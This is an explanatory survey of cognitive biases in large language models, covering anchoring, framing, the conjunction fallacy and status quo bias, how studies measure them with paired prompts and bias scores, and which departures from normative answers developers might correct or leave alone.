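# Removing cognitive biases from language models: methods, tests and costs

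## Cognitive biases in people and in language models

A cognitive bias is a pattern of judgements or choices that consistently depart from a stated norm in the same direction. Psychologists, most famously Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, have documented dozens in people since the early 1970s. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make some of the same errors. Researchers have measured these errors since about 2022 and increasingly try to remove them, either by training a model further or by adjusting it while it runs.

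A bias exists only relative to a normative benchmark, which is the correct answer to a task according to logic, probability theory or decision theory. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) adopt the usual standard, by which a human or artificial agent is rational if it reasons by the rules of logic and probability. The benchmark is undisputed for some tasks, but the right answer is much less obvious for others, such as advising whether to keep a policy that is already in force.

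Psychologists trace many biases to heuristics, which are simple rules of judgement that use little information and often work, but fail in predictable cases. One such rule is to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) gives the case of a traveller who remembers a friend's emergency landing and decides that driving must be safer than flying. Researchers still disagree about whether "bias" is the right word for such failures. One school holds that heuristics err only outside the settings they suit. Both sides accept, as *CogBias* (2026) notes, that people depart systematically from the normative answers in the laboratory.

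Social stereotyping, where someone judges a person by their group, is a different subject with a larger literature, and its norm is usually fairness rather than logic. The two subjects overlap somewhat. Knipper and colleagues give, as one example of a cognitive bias, the guess that a man in overalls is the electrician and not the therapist.

Random error also differs from bias. Suppose the right answer is 50. A model that answers 30, 50 and 70 on three tries is noisy but not biased, and averaging its answers gives 50. A model that answers 60 every time has a bias of 10, which averaging won't remove.

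### Five examples

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a number that has nothing to do with the question. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues, legal professionals rolled dice before proposing a prison sentence. They proposed an average of 5.28 months after rolling a 3 and 7.81 months after rolling a 9.

*Framing* is a change of choice when only the description of the options changes. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic version, 600 people face a deadly disease, and participants choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. The certain outcome can be described as 200 people saved or as 400 people dying. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of participants chose the certain one, compared with 22% when they were described in terms of deaths.

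The best-known example of the *conjunction fallacy* is the Linda problem. People are told that Linda is 31, is outspoken, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They are then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, but it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any two statements A and B.

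*Belief bias*, which researchers also call the content effect, is the influence of a conclusion's believability on judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" seems valid to many readers. The flaw is plain when "roses" is replaced with "cats", although the form of the argument is the same.

*Extrapolation of recent trends* appears in forecasting, for example when a share price has risen four months in a row and the forecaster predicts that it will keep rising. If the monthly changes are independent, the past rises don't help predict the next change. If the price tends to return to a long-run average, the forecast should move back towards that average. The benchmark for judging the forecast therefore depends on the process that generates the prices, which the forecaster often does not know.

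### How developers build a model

Developers first train a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. All later training is called post-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Reasoning training, the newest stage, rewards correct solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check. Models trained this way write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

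Human judgement enters at more than one of these points. If writers habitually describe vivid risks as likely ones, a network that predicts their words well will do so too. A rater who likes a conclusion may rate a bad argument for it too highly, and the reward model then learns to do the same. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) names both routes and adds a third, the model's architecture. The standard design processes each word using only the words before it, which can favour some positions in a text whatever the training data contain. Experiments that compare models before and after each stage can test how much that stage contributes.

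### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

An early study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), used the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. To prevent models from reproducing solutions from their training data, the researchers used 150 new variants of the puzzles. They also included 50 trick questions, such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" They sorted the answers into correct, intuitive but wrong, and neither.

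Small early models such as GPT-1 mostly produced nonsense. Larger models tended to make the same intuitive error as people, which accounted for 56% of answers from BLOOM, 63% from LLaMA, and an average of 84.5% from the largest GPT-3 models. The error then nearly disappeared in ChatGPT and GPT-4, which answered 79.5% and 97% of the 200 questions correctly, compared with 10.5% for the last GPT-3 model in the series.

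GPT-3's errors on the bat-and-ball puzzles were not due to weak arithmetic, since it got every one right when Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase "more than". Asking it to think step by step barely helped (18% correct on the puzzles), but 45 worked examples in the prompt brought it close to ChatGPT's level. OpenAI had not published how it trained the newer models, so Hagendorff and Fabi could only guess that they did better because of general training on step-by-step reasoning.

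A year later, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models twelve tasks, including the Linda problem, ten times each. They assessed whether each answer was correct and whether it was human-like. GPT-4 did best, giving the correct answer with correct reasoning 69.2% of the time. In all seven models, most wrong answers were unlike the errors people make. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7% of its answers, but about 44% of its answers were wrong in other ways. The same model could also solve a task on one try and fail it on the next.

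The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hagendorff and Fabi's puzzles each have one obvious trap, whereas there are many ways to get a conditional probability problem wrong. The small Llama 2 models in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study also failed much as Hagendorff and Fabi's early models had. But Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's result still matters for debiasing, because it shows that a wrong answer to a bias question is not by itself evidence that the model has the bias.

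### Models of 2025 and 2026

Knipper and colleagues collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models, using 220 scenario templates that covered eight biases. Between 17.8% and 57.3% of the answers fitted the bias in question. Larger models tended to be less biased. The paper gives a figure of 39.5% for this effect but defines it in two incompatible ways, as the share of cases in which models above 32 billion parameters were less biased and as the largest reduction in bias, so only the direction is safe to use. More detailed prompts reduced most biases, by up to 14.9%, but increased the tendency to blame behaviour on character instead of circumstances by up to 8.8%. These percentages are probably upper limits, because the researchers classed an answer as biased by its content, without a matched question that lacked the misleading cue, so plain ignorance can count as bias. The newest models tested,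 such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, are now several generations old.

Current systems rarely make errors on the textbook problems. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Jev, a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev answered all 4,500 cognitive reflection questions correctly and solved a classic Linda-type conjunction problem in all 500 tries. But it got a reworded version of that problem wrong all 500 times, with a reported confidence of about 95%. Across 30 other conjunction tasks, it broke the conjunction rule in 54% of its answers.

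Jev may be an outlier. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found that five general-purpose models violated the conjunction rule in 0–10% of cases, and *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5 broke it in 18.8% of judgements and people in 58.5%. Still, Jev's 500 out of 500 in both directions clearly shows that results on a famous test item can be a very poor guide to results on similar items.

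Anchoring has been more persistent, though its size varies enormously between models. Jhang gave models a factual question along with a number that the prompt described as randomly generated, and scored how far their estimates followed the number, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full proportion). The small open model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, while the estimates of two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly moved. This may be partly because GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly. Confidence also seems to matter. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident but wrong, and gave way when they were right but unsure.

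The anchor still has some effect when there is no fact to recall. The sentences Jev proposed were 0.3 months longer when the dice totalled 9 than when they totalled 3, about an eighth of the shift among the legal professionals. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, most of them from 2025, on 30 management decisions covering six biases, and found anchoring in every model.

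Kraishan also found that rewording the options shifted the models' choices in the opposite direction to people's. Three more biases tended to be reversed in all seven models, but with only five questions per bias, the choice of questions may explain those reversals. Imperatrice and colleagues saw something similar in the probabilities behind Jev's answers. Jev's choices barely changed with the frame, but the loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 points in the original problem and lowered it by about 11 points in an edited one. A yes-or-no test for the human framing effect would pass both Kraishan's models and Jev, even though the wording affects them all.

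Reasoning did not help in Kraishan's experiment either. Models that reason before answering were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. However, the reasoning was brief (GPT-5.1 used under 120 tokens on average, about a paragraph), so the effect of long reasoning remains unknown.

In October 2026, the press reported a finding about status quo bias, the preference for whatever is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo gave six chatbots policy dilemmas in two versions. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one dilemma, which asked whether wind farms should pause their turbines while birds migrate if doing so gives up 1% of the emissions they save. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already policy, the same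 chatbot advised keeping it. Across 28,800 answers, the chatbots favored going ahead with existing plans about 70% of the time and with new ones 34% of the time. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) presents this as bad news for the climate, but the researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating.

Some of that gap may not be an error. Somebody has already weighed a policy that is in force, and repealing it has its own costs. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) counts sticking with the current option as biased only when the alternative has the higher expected value. Jhang's experiment removed these reasons for favoring the status quo by telling models that it had come about at random and that switching was free. No effect then held up in any of the five models formally tested, though the tests could have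 missed a small one. The contrast suggests that chatbots treat the fact that a policy is already in place as information, which a good adviser might also do.

A model that changes its advice with the grammar of the question is harder to defend. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to PsyPost, the models favoured inaction more than people did. The models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could flip their recommendation, a pattern the human participants did not show.

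Cho and Koshiyama found another inconsistency of this kind when they asked 16 models for the probability that a venture succeeds and, separately, that it fails. For 14 of them, including GPT-5.4, the two answers added up to more than 100%, which breaks the rules of probability in a consistent direction. They call this optimism, but a model that overestimates the probability of whichever outcome the question names would produce the same sum.

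So better models still make these errors, and the errors have become less like ours. Song and colleagues add that biases reduced in one context often return in another. Anyone trying to train biases away therefore has to ask whether training can remove a measured bias, how to tell whether the bias is gone or only the test score has improved, and what the model loses in the process, for instance in its ability to predict what people, who make errors too, will do.

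## Deciding which departures from the norm should be corrected

To train a bias away, a developer has to decide what the model should answer instead. For the bat-and-ball problem, simple arithmetic gives the correct answer. The decision is much harder when a chatbot advises a retired couple to keep their savings in bonds, because whether the advice is too cautious depends on how badly a loss would hurt them. If the developer picks the wrong target, training will produce a new error even though the test score will go up.

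### Beliefs and preferences

Some questions are about what is true, or how likely it is. If the prompt contains the relevant facts, the answer follows from logic or probability theory, and people should agree on it even if they want different things. Other questions are about what to choose, and the usual norm for these is expected utility theory. The chooser gives each possible outcome a number for how good it would be (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. The chooser decides the utilities, so someone who takes a sure $450 over an even chance of $1,000 gives up $50 on average but doesn't violate the norm.

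The theory rules out inconsistency. Kahneman and Tversky devised a pair of problems that shows it. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the certain option in the first problem but gamble in the second, even though both offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

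Much the same is true of delay. Preferring $100 today to $110 tomorrow shows impatience, which is a taste. But someone who also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days will want to change that plan on day 30. Questions about preference therefore tend to mix tastes, which nobody else can mark wrong, with a requirement of consistency that a computer can check.

### How beliefs and choices change as models grow

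The distinction between beliefs and preferences matters in practice because the two kinds of answer have moved in opposite directions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 sixteen classic questions. Ten questions concerned beliefs and tested for errors such as the conjunction fallacy, anchoring and overconfidence. Six concerned preferences, five of them about risk or unknown odds and one about delay. The models were a large one, a smaller one of the same generation and a large one from the previous generation from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers generally asked each question 100 times and classified each answer as rational, human-like (the error most people make) or other.

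Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the sharpest split, answering all ten belief questions rationally but giving the typical human answer to five of the six preference questions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were each mostly rational on eight belief questions, while GPT-4 was mostly human-like on three preference questions and Claude 3 Opus on four. On belief questions, the newer large models were 41 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than their predecessors and 24 points more likely than smaller models from the same families. On preference questions, they were 23 points less likely to do so than their predecessors and 33 points less likely than the smaller models.

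A forecasting task supports the result for beliefs. The researchers gave six of the models charts of a series that follows the rule x<sub>t</sub> = μ + ρx<sub>t−1</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>, where ρ is the share of the current value that carries over to the next step and ε is random noise. If μ is 0, ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 50, the best forecast is 10. People tend to extrapolate recent trends, which here means forecasting as if ρ were larger than it is. The smaller models did this too, while the large ones came close to the true ρ. But even the large models overestimated ρ when they forecast five steps ahead or when the prompt told them the form of the equation.

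The evidence on preferences is weaker. It comes from only six questions, and a task with price charts of 1,000 real shares, which Bini and colleagues present as further support, adds little. People invest more in a share when the most eye-catching parts of its chart show good returns. The smaller models mostly showed the opposite tendency. Adding up the reported coefficients shows that most of the larger models did too, but less strongly, and that only Claude 3 Opus shared the human tendency, slightly.

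Another problem is that the scoring treats caution as part of being rational. In the pair of gambles above, the researchers count a model as rational only if it takes the sure option both times. They classify a model that gambles both times as "other", although its choices are just as consistent.

Asking models to be rational changed little. Telling each model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. On the three questions about gains, losses and odds, adding a four-step recipe for computing expected utility brought no reliable change. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid those mistakes, lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points. The researchers suspect information overload. Describing the human pattern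 in detail may also have made the models more likely to reproduce it. Other debiasing prompts have worsened answers too, on tasks such as discounting and accounting, so a developer can't assume that stating the norm in a prompt will bring a model's answers closer to it.

### Whose preferences count

Models that reason before they answer seem to choose differently. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that such models satisfied the axioms behind expected utility theory more often than models that answered immediately. Without other instructions, they picked whichever option paid more on average. The closest measurements come from one small model, Qwen3-4B, which switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble as soon as the gamble's average payoff was larger. It showed little of the usual human aversion to losses, though it strongly preferred known odds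 to unknown ones. The human-like choices that Bini and colleagues measured may therefore be limited to models from before 2025, although one small model is weak evidence for that.

It would be a mistake to correct a model's biases by making it always maximise the average payoff. One example from Tak and colleagues is a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, but a user who needs $5 for the bus home should take the $5. Expected utility theory allows for this, but a model that always maximises average dollars would choose the gamble.

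A model's own preferences don't deserve the deference we give to people's caution, because the model doesn't have to live with the result. A chatbot advising someone on their savings should go by that person's preferences. A model's preferences are also easy to change. When Tak and colleagues told models to simulate even mild fear, the models stopped gambling altogether.

A gambling task can separate errors of belief from differences in taste. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed five models and 120 people a row of ten boxes, some red and some blue, with a coin hidden in one of them. Players named a colour and staked part of their points on it. The models almost always named the more common colour. People did so less reliably, which is an error because they could see all the boxes. How much to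 stake, however, is a matter of taste. With six boxes against four, people staked around 25% of their points, and they staked much more as the odds improved. Two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, staked about 90% whatever the odds.

Whether the human stakes or the 90% stakes were correct depends on what the points are for. Suppose a winning bet pays out as much as the player staked. A player who cares only about average winnings should stake as much as the rules allow whenever the odds are favourable. A player whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth minds heavy losses much more, and should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of that wealth, where p is the chance of winning. This fraction is 20% at six boxes to four and 80% at nine to one, which looks similar to what people staked. Training a model on either set of stakes would build one of these attitudes to risk into it for every user.

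Fairness raises the same issue more sharply. In a public goods game, each player receives tokens and may put some into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. The group does best if everybody contributes everything, but each player earns most by keeping everything. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores a model as more rational the more tokens it keeps, and also counts betrayal as rational in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. This is correct for a player who cares only about their own payoff. Many people care about more than that, and a model trained to score higher on these games would free-ride on their behalf. Another part of the benchmark rewards cooperation in games that go on indefinitely, so even within one test the target depends on whose benefit counts.

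### When a biased estimate is the more accurate one

So far it has seemed safe to correct errors of belief. There is a serious argument against that as well, and it comes from statistics. Statisticians use "bias" for the difference between the average of a method's estimates and the truth. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, start from a standard result about the average squared error of a prediction:

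total error = bias² + variance + noise

Variance measures how much the estimates vary from one data sample to the next. Noise is the randomness in the outcome, which no method can remove. Adding some bias can therefore reduce a method's total error, provided that the variance falls by more than the bias adds to the error.

Suppose the true value is 10, and ignore irreducible noise. An unbiased estimate with a variance of 25 has a mean squared error of 25. Now suppose a forecaster combines that estimate, weighted 0.8, with a prior guess of 5, weighted 0.2. The average result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, so the bias is −1. The variance falls to 0.8² × 25 = 16. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 1 + 16 = 17, which is about a third lower even though the guess was only half the true value.

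With these weights, the guess helps only if it is within 15 of the truth, and it helps less as data accumulate. If the forecaster can average nine independent estimates, the variance falls to 25/9, and the two methods tie with an error of about 2.8. With more than nine, the unbiased method has the smaller error.

Simple rules can be more accurate for this reason. Take-the-best, a rule that Gigerenzer and Brighton describe, picks the larger of two things by checking clues from most to least reliable and stopping at the first one that separates them. To judge which of two cities has more people, the rule might stop at whether each has a team in the top football league. Across 20 data sets, take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average and predicted new cases better than multiple regression, which used 7.7. On city sizes it also beat a small neural network and three other complex methods, once the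 researchers tested each method only on cities it had not been trained on. Its success depends on the setting, however, and in one artificial environment it did worse than a more elaborate version of itself.

This is a good argument against forcing a model to weigh every piece of evidence, but not a defence of cognitive biases in general, because a statistical bias need not violate any norm of reasoning. Probability theory recommends blending a noisy estimate with a sensible prior guess, but not anchoring on a random number. If the forecaster gives a weight of 0.2 to a number drawn at random between 0 and 100, the total error rises from 25 to about 113, because the number adds both bias and variance.

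### Whether a model needs shortcuts

Another defence of heuristics is that they save time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that people often use the mental strategy with the highest expected utility after subtracting the time and effort it is expected to take. A shopper who stops at the first acceptable coat may do better overall than one who inspects every coat in town. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that even an irrational fear of flying may come from focusing limited attention on the outcomes that matter most. However, they present the idea as a way to build models of the mind, and say they did not design it as a new standard for judging whether people's answers are right.

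*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) derives many features of human thought from limits on time, computation and communication, and discusses how human and artificial intelligence may differ. A language model's limits are different from a person's. It can read a long contract in seconds, and its developer can run a thousand copies at once. If people take shortcuts because they are short of time, that reason doesn't justify the same shortcuts in a model.

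The reply is only partly right. Faster computers don't make up for scarce data. Somebody forecasting the sales of a new kind of drug may have only four comparable launches to go on, however fast the computer. The statistical argument doesn't depend on the effort of thinking either. Gigerenzer and Brighton stress that ignoring information can improve accuracy even when gathering and processing it takes no effort. Computation also remains finite. They give the example of chess, where neither a grandmaster nor a computer can find the best line of play because there are too many positions to search. And the principle that Lieder and Griffiths apply to people came from artificial intelligence researchers, who devised it to define the best program for a given piece of hardware.

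So machines need shortcuts too, but ones that suit their own limits. Many of a language model's shortcuts come from text by writers with quite different limits, so there is little reason to expect them to suit the model. A developer can test whether a shortcut does by giving the model more room to reason. If the error shrinks, the shortcut was probably saving time, and the developer can decide whether avoiding the error is worth the extra computing. In Kraishan's experiment, more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias, which suggests that some errors don't save the model any computing, although the reasoning there was short.

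### Is the Linda answer an error?

Even in a textbook case, people can disagree about whether there is an error to correct. Everyone accepts that P(A and B) ≤ P(A), but it is disputed whether people who say Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller are denying this rule. Lieder and Griffiths note that later research has challenged many supposed errors, in some cases because participants were pursuing a different goal from the one the experimenter intended.

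The critics argue that people interpret the Linda question as they would ordinary language. When a waiter offers "tea, or tea with milk", the customer understands "tea" to mean tea without milk. A reader who sees "bank teller" listed beside "bank teller who is active in the feminist movement" may likewise take the first option to mean a teller who is not a feminist. If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and four out of five tellers like her are feminists, she has a 4% chance of being a feminist teller and a 1% chance of being a non-feminist one. On that reading, it is correct to rank the feminist teller as more probable. Critics also point out that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech, and that people make the error less often when asked how many women out of 100 fit each description.

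Tversky and Kahneman anticipated part of the language argument. In one version of the problem, they described the shorter option as a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement. Fewer people then made the error, but many still did. The argument therefore explains some of the wrong answers, but the rest reflect a real fallacy.

Researchers can avoid this dispute more easily with a language model by asking for the two probabilities in separate conversations, so that neither option affects how the model interprets the other. A model that then gives 5% for a bank teller and 10% for a feminist bank teller has contradicted itself, and training it to avoid that contradiction is safe. Training on the original multiple-choice version is riskier, because a model that learns to take every such phrase literally may get better at the Linda problem but worse at understanding ordinary requests,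 such as a customer asking for tea. It may also bring little improvement, since the large models from all four companies answered Bini and colleagues' conjunction question correctly every time.

### Keeping some heuristics and letting models abstain

In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should moderate heuristics instead of eliminating them all, and should let a model decline to answer when it is unsure. They wrote 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases and gave them to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Some prompts asked the model to look for cognitive biases in general, and others named the bias. In half of the runs, the model could also choose "I am not sure".

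When GPT-4 had to answer, it got 33% of questions right with a plain prompt, 68% with the general warning and 79% with the specific one. With the specific warning and the option to abstain, it abstained on 40% of questions and got 93.5% of the others right. Counting every question, it was right on 56% and wrong on about 4%.

Whether abstention is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Abstention reduced wrong answers by about 17 percentage points and right answers by about 23. If abstaining does neither good nor harm, it is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That seems likely for a question about a drug dose but unlikely for one in a pub quiz. The general warning made GPT-4 much more likely to abstain. When given the option, it abstained on all 15 conjunction questions and all 30 questions about overconfidence.

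The specific warning also reveals much of the solution, because a user who could name the bias in a question would need little help. Zhong and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-4o, guess the bias first, and it named the exact one 65% of the time. Looking for biases also sometimes reduced accuracy. When the models had to answer, the general warning lowered accuracy on the anchoring questions in all three, for instance from 80% to 65% in Gemini.

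None of this tests the paper's more interesting claim, that some heuristics are worth keeping. Every question has one correct answer and is designed to make the shortcut fail, so the questions can't show where a heuristic helps. A fair test would include cases in which the shortcut does better than the longer method, as take-the-best does with cities, and would check whether debiasing makes the model worse at them.

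### A rule for sorting biases

These arguments support a fairly simple procedure that starts with checking consistency. If a model's answer changes with a random number, or with a rewording that leaves the facts the same, the developer should correct it, whether the answer expresses a belief or a choice. For choices, the developer should train the model to give the same answer to both versions. Training it to give the cautious answer to both would add a preference for caution.

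If the model's answer is stable but departs from the norm, the developer should next check whether the facts in the prompt determine the right answer. If they do, the developer should correct the model's answer. If the model has to predict something uncertain, the developer should compare its shortcut with the supposedly better method on new cases from the setting where people will use the model, and keep the shortcut if it predicts better.

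The model should ask when the answer depends on someone's attitude to risk, delay or fairness, or on a fact that only the user knows. Building in one answer for everybody can seem paternalistic, even when that answer comes from a respectable theory. However, questions take up the user's time, and a model that asks about everything is as tiresome as one that abstains on 40% of a test. For small decisions, the model can usually just state its assumption and say how the advice would change without it.

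| Departure from the norm | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate follows the roll of a die | Correct | The roll has no bearing on the answer |
| Separate questions yield a higher probability for "A and B" than for "A" | Correct | No reading makes the two numbers consistent |
| A choice flips between "200 saved" and "400 die" | Correct the flip, then ask about risk | The outcomes are identical, but either choice can be reasonable |
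| A forecast from a few cases leans towards the usual rate | Leave alone if it predicts better | The drop in variance can outweigh the bias |
| In a list, "bank teller" means "teller who is not a feminist" | Leave alone | This is how people ordinarily speak |
| A sure $5 wins over a 10% chance of $100 | Ask the user | It depends on what the user needs the money for |
| A player contributes to the common pot | Ask the user | It depends on how much the user cares about the others |

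Developers need to separate some biases into parts before deciding what to correct. Part of status quo bias, for example, may be a fair allowance for the time, money and effort that change takes. A chatbot could ask the user what switching would require, and the developer would need to correct only the preference for the status quo that remains when the answer is "nothing".

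## Measuring a bias before training

Before training a model to ignore random numbers in a prompt, a developer has to measure how much they affect its answers. A single answer isn't enough. If a model acting as a marketing manager puts 60% of a budget into social media, a number earlier in the prompt might have pushed the answer up, or the model might have chosen 60% anyway. Researchers therefore ask the question twice, in separate conversations. The control prompt contains only the question, and the treatment prompt adds a cue that should make no difference. If the answers differ in the same direction across many scenarios, the model has the bias.

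### From two answers to a score

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) provides such a pair of prompts for each of 30 biases. In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media. The control prompt has the model choose an allocation level from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. The treatment prompt contains the same question, preceded by one about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. A program picks the 87, so the number is unrelated to the campaign's needs.

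The usual form of their bias score is:

bias score = k × (a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>2</sub>) / max(a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>)

Here a<sub>1</sub> is the control answer, a<sub>2</sub> is the treatment answer, and k is either 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the answer shifted in the same direction as people's answers do. For example, suppose the model allocates 40% in the control and 60% in the treatment. With k = −1, the score is −(40 − 60)/60, or 0.33. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means the two answers were the same.

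This simple version gives a score with the wrong sign if the anchor is below the control answer. For example, if the anchor is 20% and the model moves from 40% to 30%, the score is −0.25 even though the model moved towards the anchor. The full formula avoids this by replacing each answer with its distance from a reference value. With the anchor as the reference, the distance falls from 20 to 10 and the score is (20 − 10)/20 = 0.5. In the first example, the move from 40% to 60% scores 0.40 instead of 0.33 when measured from 90%, the option closest to 87%.

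The division also gives the same ten-point move a lower score when the answers are higher. A move from 10% to 20% scores 0.5, while a move from 80% to 90% scores 0.11. If training made a model allocate more money in general, its anchoring score would fall even if every anchor still moved its answers by ten points, so the raw answers are worth recording along with the scores.

### The Malberg benchmark

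To choose their 30 biases, Malberg and colleagues ranked the 188 on a popular chart by how many management publications mention each one. They replaced three they couldn't test on a language model and two that duplicated others. The benchmark therefore covers the biases that management researchers write about, which may not be the ones that do the most harm in a chatbot.

GPT-4o then wrote 200 scenarios, covering eight management jobs in each of 25 industries, and filled the gaps in the prompts to suit each one. Each combination of bias and scenario had five variations, some with different anchor values, for a total of 30 × 200 × 5 = 30,000 test cases. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result. They reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests, because many models favour options in certain positions. They ask developers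 not to train on the cases, since a model trained on them can improve its score without losing the bias.

They tested 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Anchoring scores averaged 0.39 and ranged from −0.05 for the small WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Framing averaged 0.41. Two biases were strongly reversed: status quo bias, at −0.42, and the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, at −0.69. On both, the models preferred change. The chatbots in the University of Waterloo's study favoured the status quo on public policy, so a status quo score from one set of questions does not reliably predict the score from another.

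A score also needs a margin of error. Suppose, for illustration, that individual test scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. If all 1,000 tests of one bias were independent, their average would have a standard error of 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016. But five variations of one scenario are likely to give similar results. If they always gave identical results, the 1,000 tests would be equivalent to only 200 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 0.035. A fall from 0.39 to 0.35 after training could then easily be due to chance, even before allowing for differences between training runs that use the same recipe.

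### What an average near zero can hide

An average of zero can mean that a cue has no effect, or that it has large effects in opposite directions. If a model scores 0.5 in a marketing scenario and −0.5 in a hiring scenario, the average is 0 although the cue changed both answers. The same can happen when averaging across models. In Malberg and colleagues' results, conservatism, the tendency to give new evidence too little weight, averaged only 0.03, but hardly any model scored near that average, and individual scores ranged from −0.44 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 0.60 (Phi-3.5).

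Dropping the minus signs before averaging prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but random variation then raises the average. Malberg and colleagues report this absolute score as well, and they included a program that picks options at random. Its ordinary average was correctly 0.00, but its absolute average was 0.54, higher than any of the 20 real models, which scored between 0.30 and 0.40. If someone picks two random points on a scale that starts at zero, the smaller is on average half the larger, so the absolute score averages about 0.5.

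Both averages can mislead. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the 20 models Malberg and colleagues tested, had the lowest score on each, 0.03 and 0.30, which would make it the least biased. But it also failed to choose any option in 33% of cases, and the researchers doubt that its behaviour is based on good reasoning.

Repeating the test can separate noise from opposite effects. A researcher can first rephrase the control prompt without adding a cue and measure how much the answers change. Only a larger change than this counts as a response to the cue. The researcher can then rerun the scenarios. If the one that scored 0.5 does so again, and the hiring scenario keeps scoring −0.5, the model has two real effects, in opposite directions, for training to remove.

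### When the anchor might be informative

A model whose answer moves towards 87% may be anchoring, or it may be treating the question as a hint, as a sensible new employee would. In ordinary conversation, a colleague who asks "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" probably has some reason to mention that figure, and the prompt doesn't say that a program picked it.

In the experiment with random numbers, Jhang separated these possibilities by attributing the same numbers to a reliable reference source in other prompts. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, and the anchoring index was:

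index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Logarithms make results for a river's length and a city's population comparable, because they measure ratios. Suppose a river is 900 km long, so the anchors are 1,350 km and 600 km, and a model estimates 1,000 km after the high anchor and 850 km after the low one (these answers are also invented). The index is ln(1,000/850)/ln(1,350/600), or about 0.20, which means the estimates differed by about a fifth as much as the anchors did.

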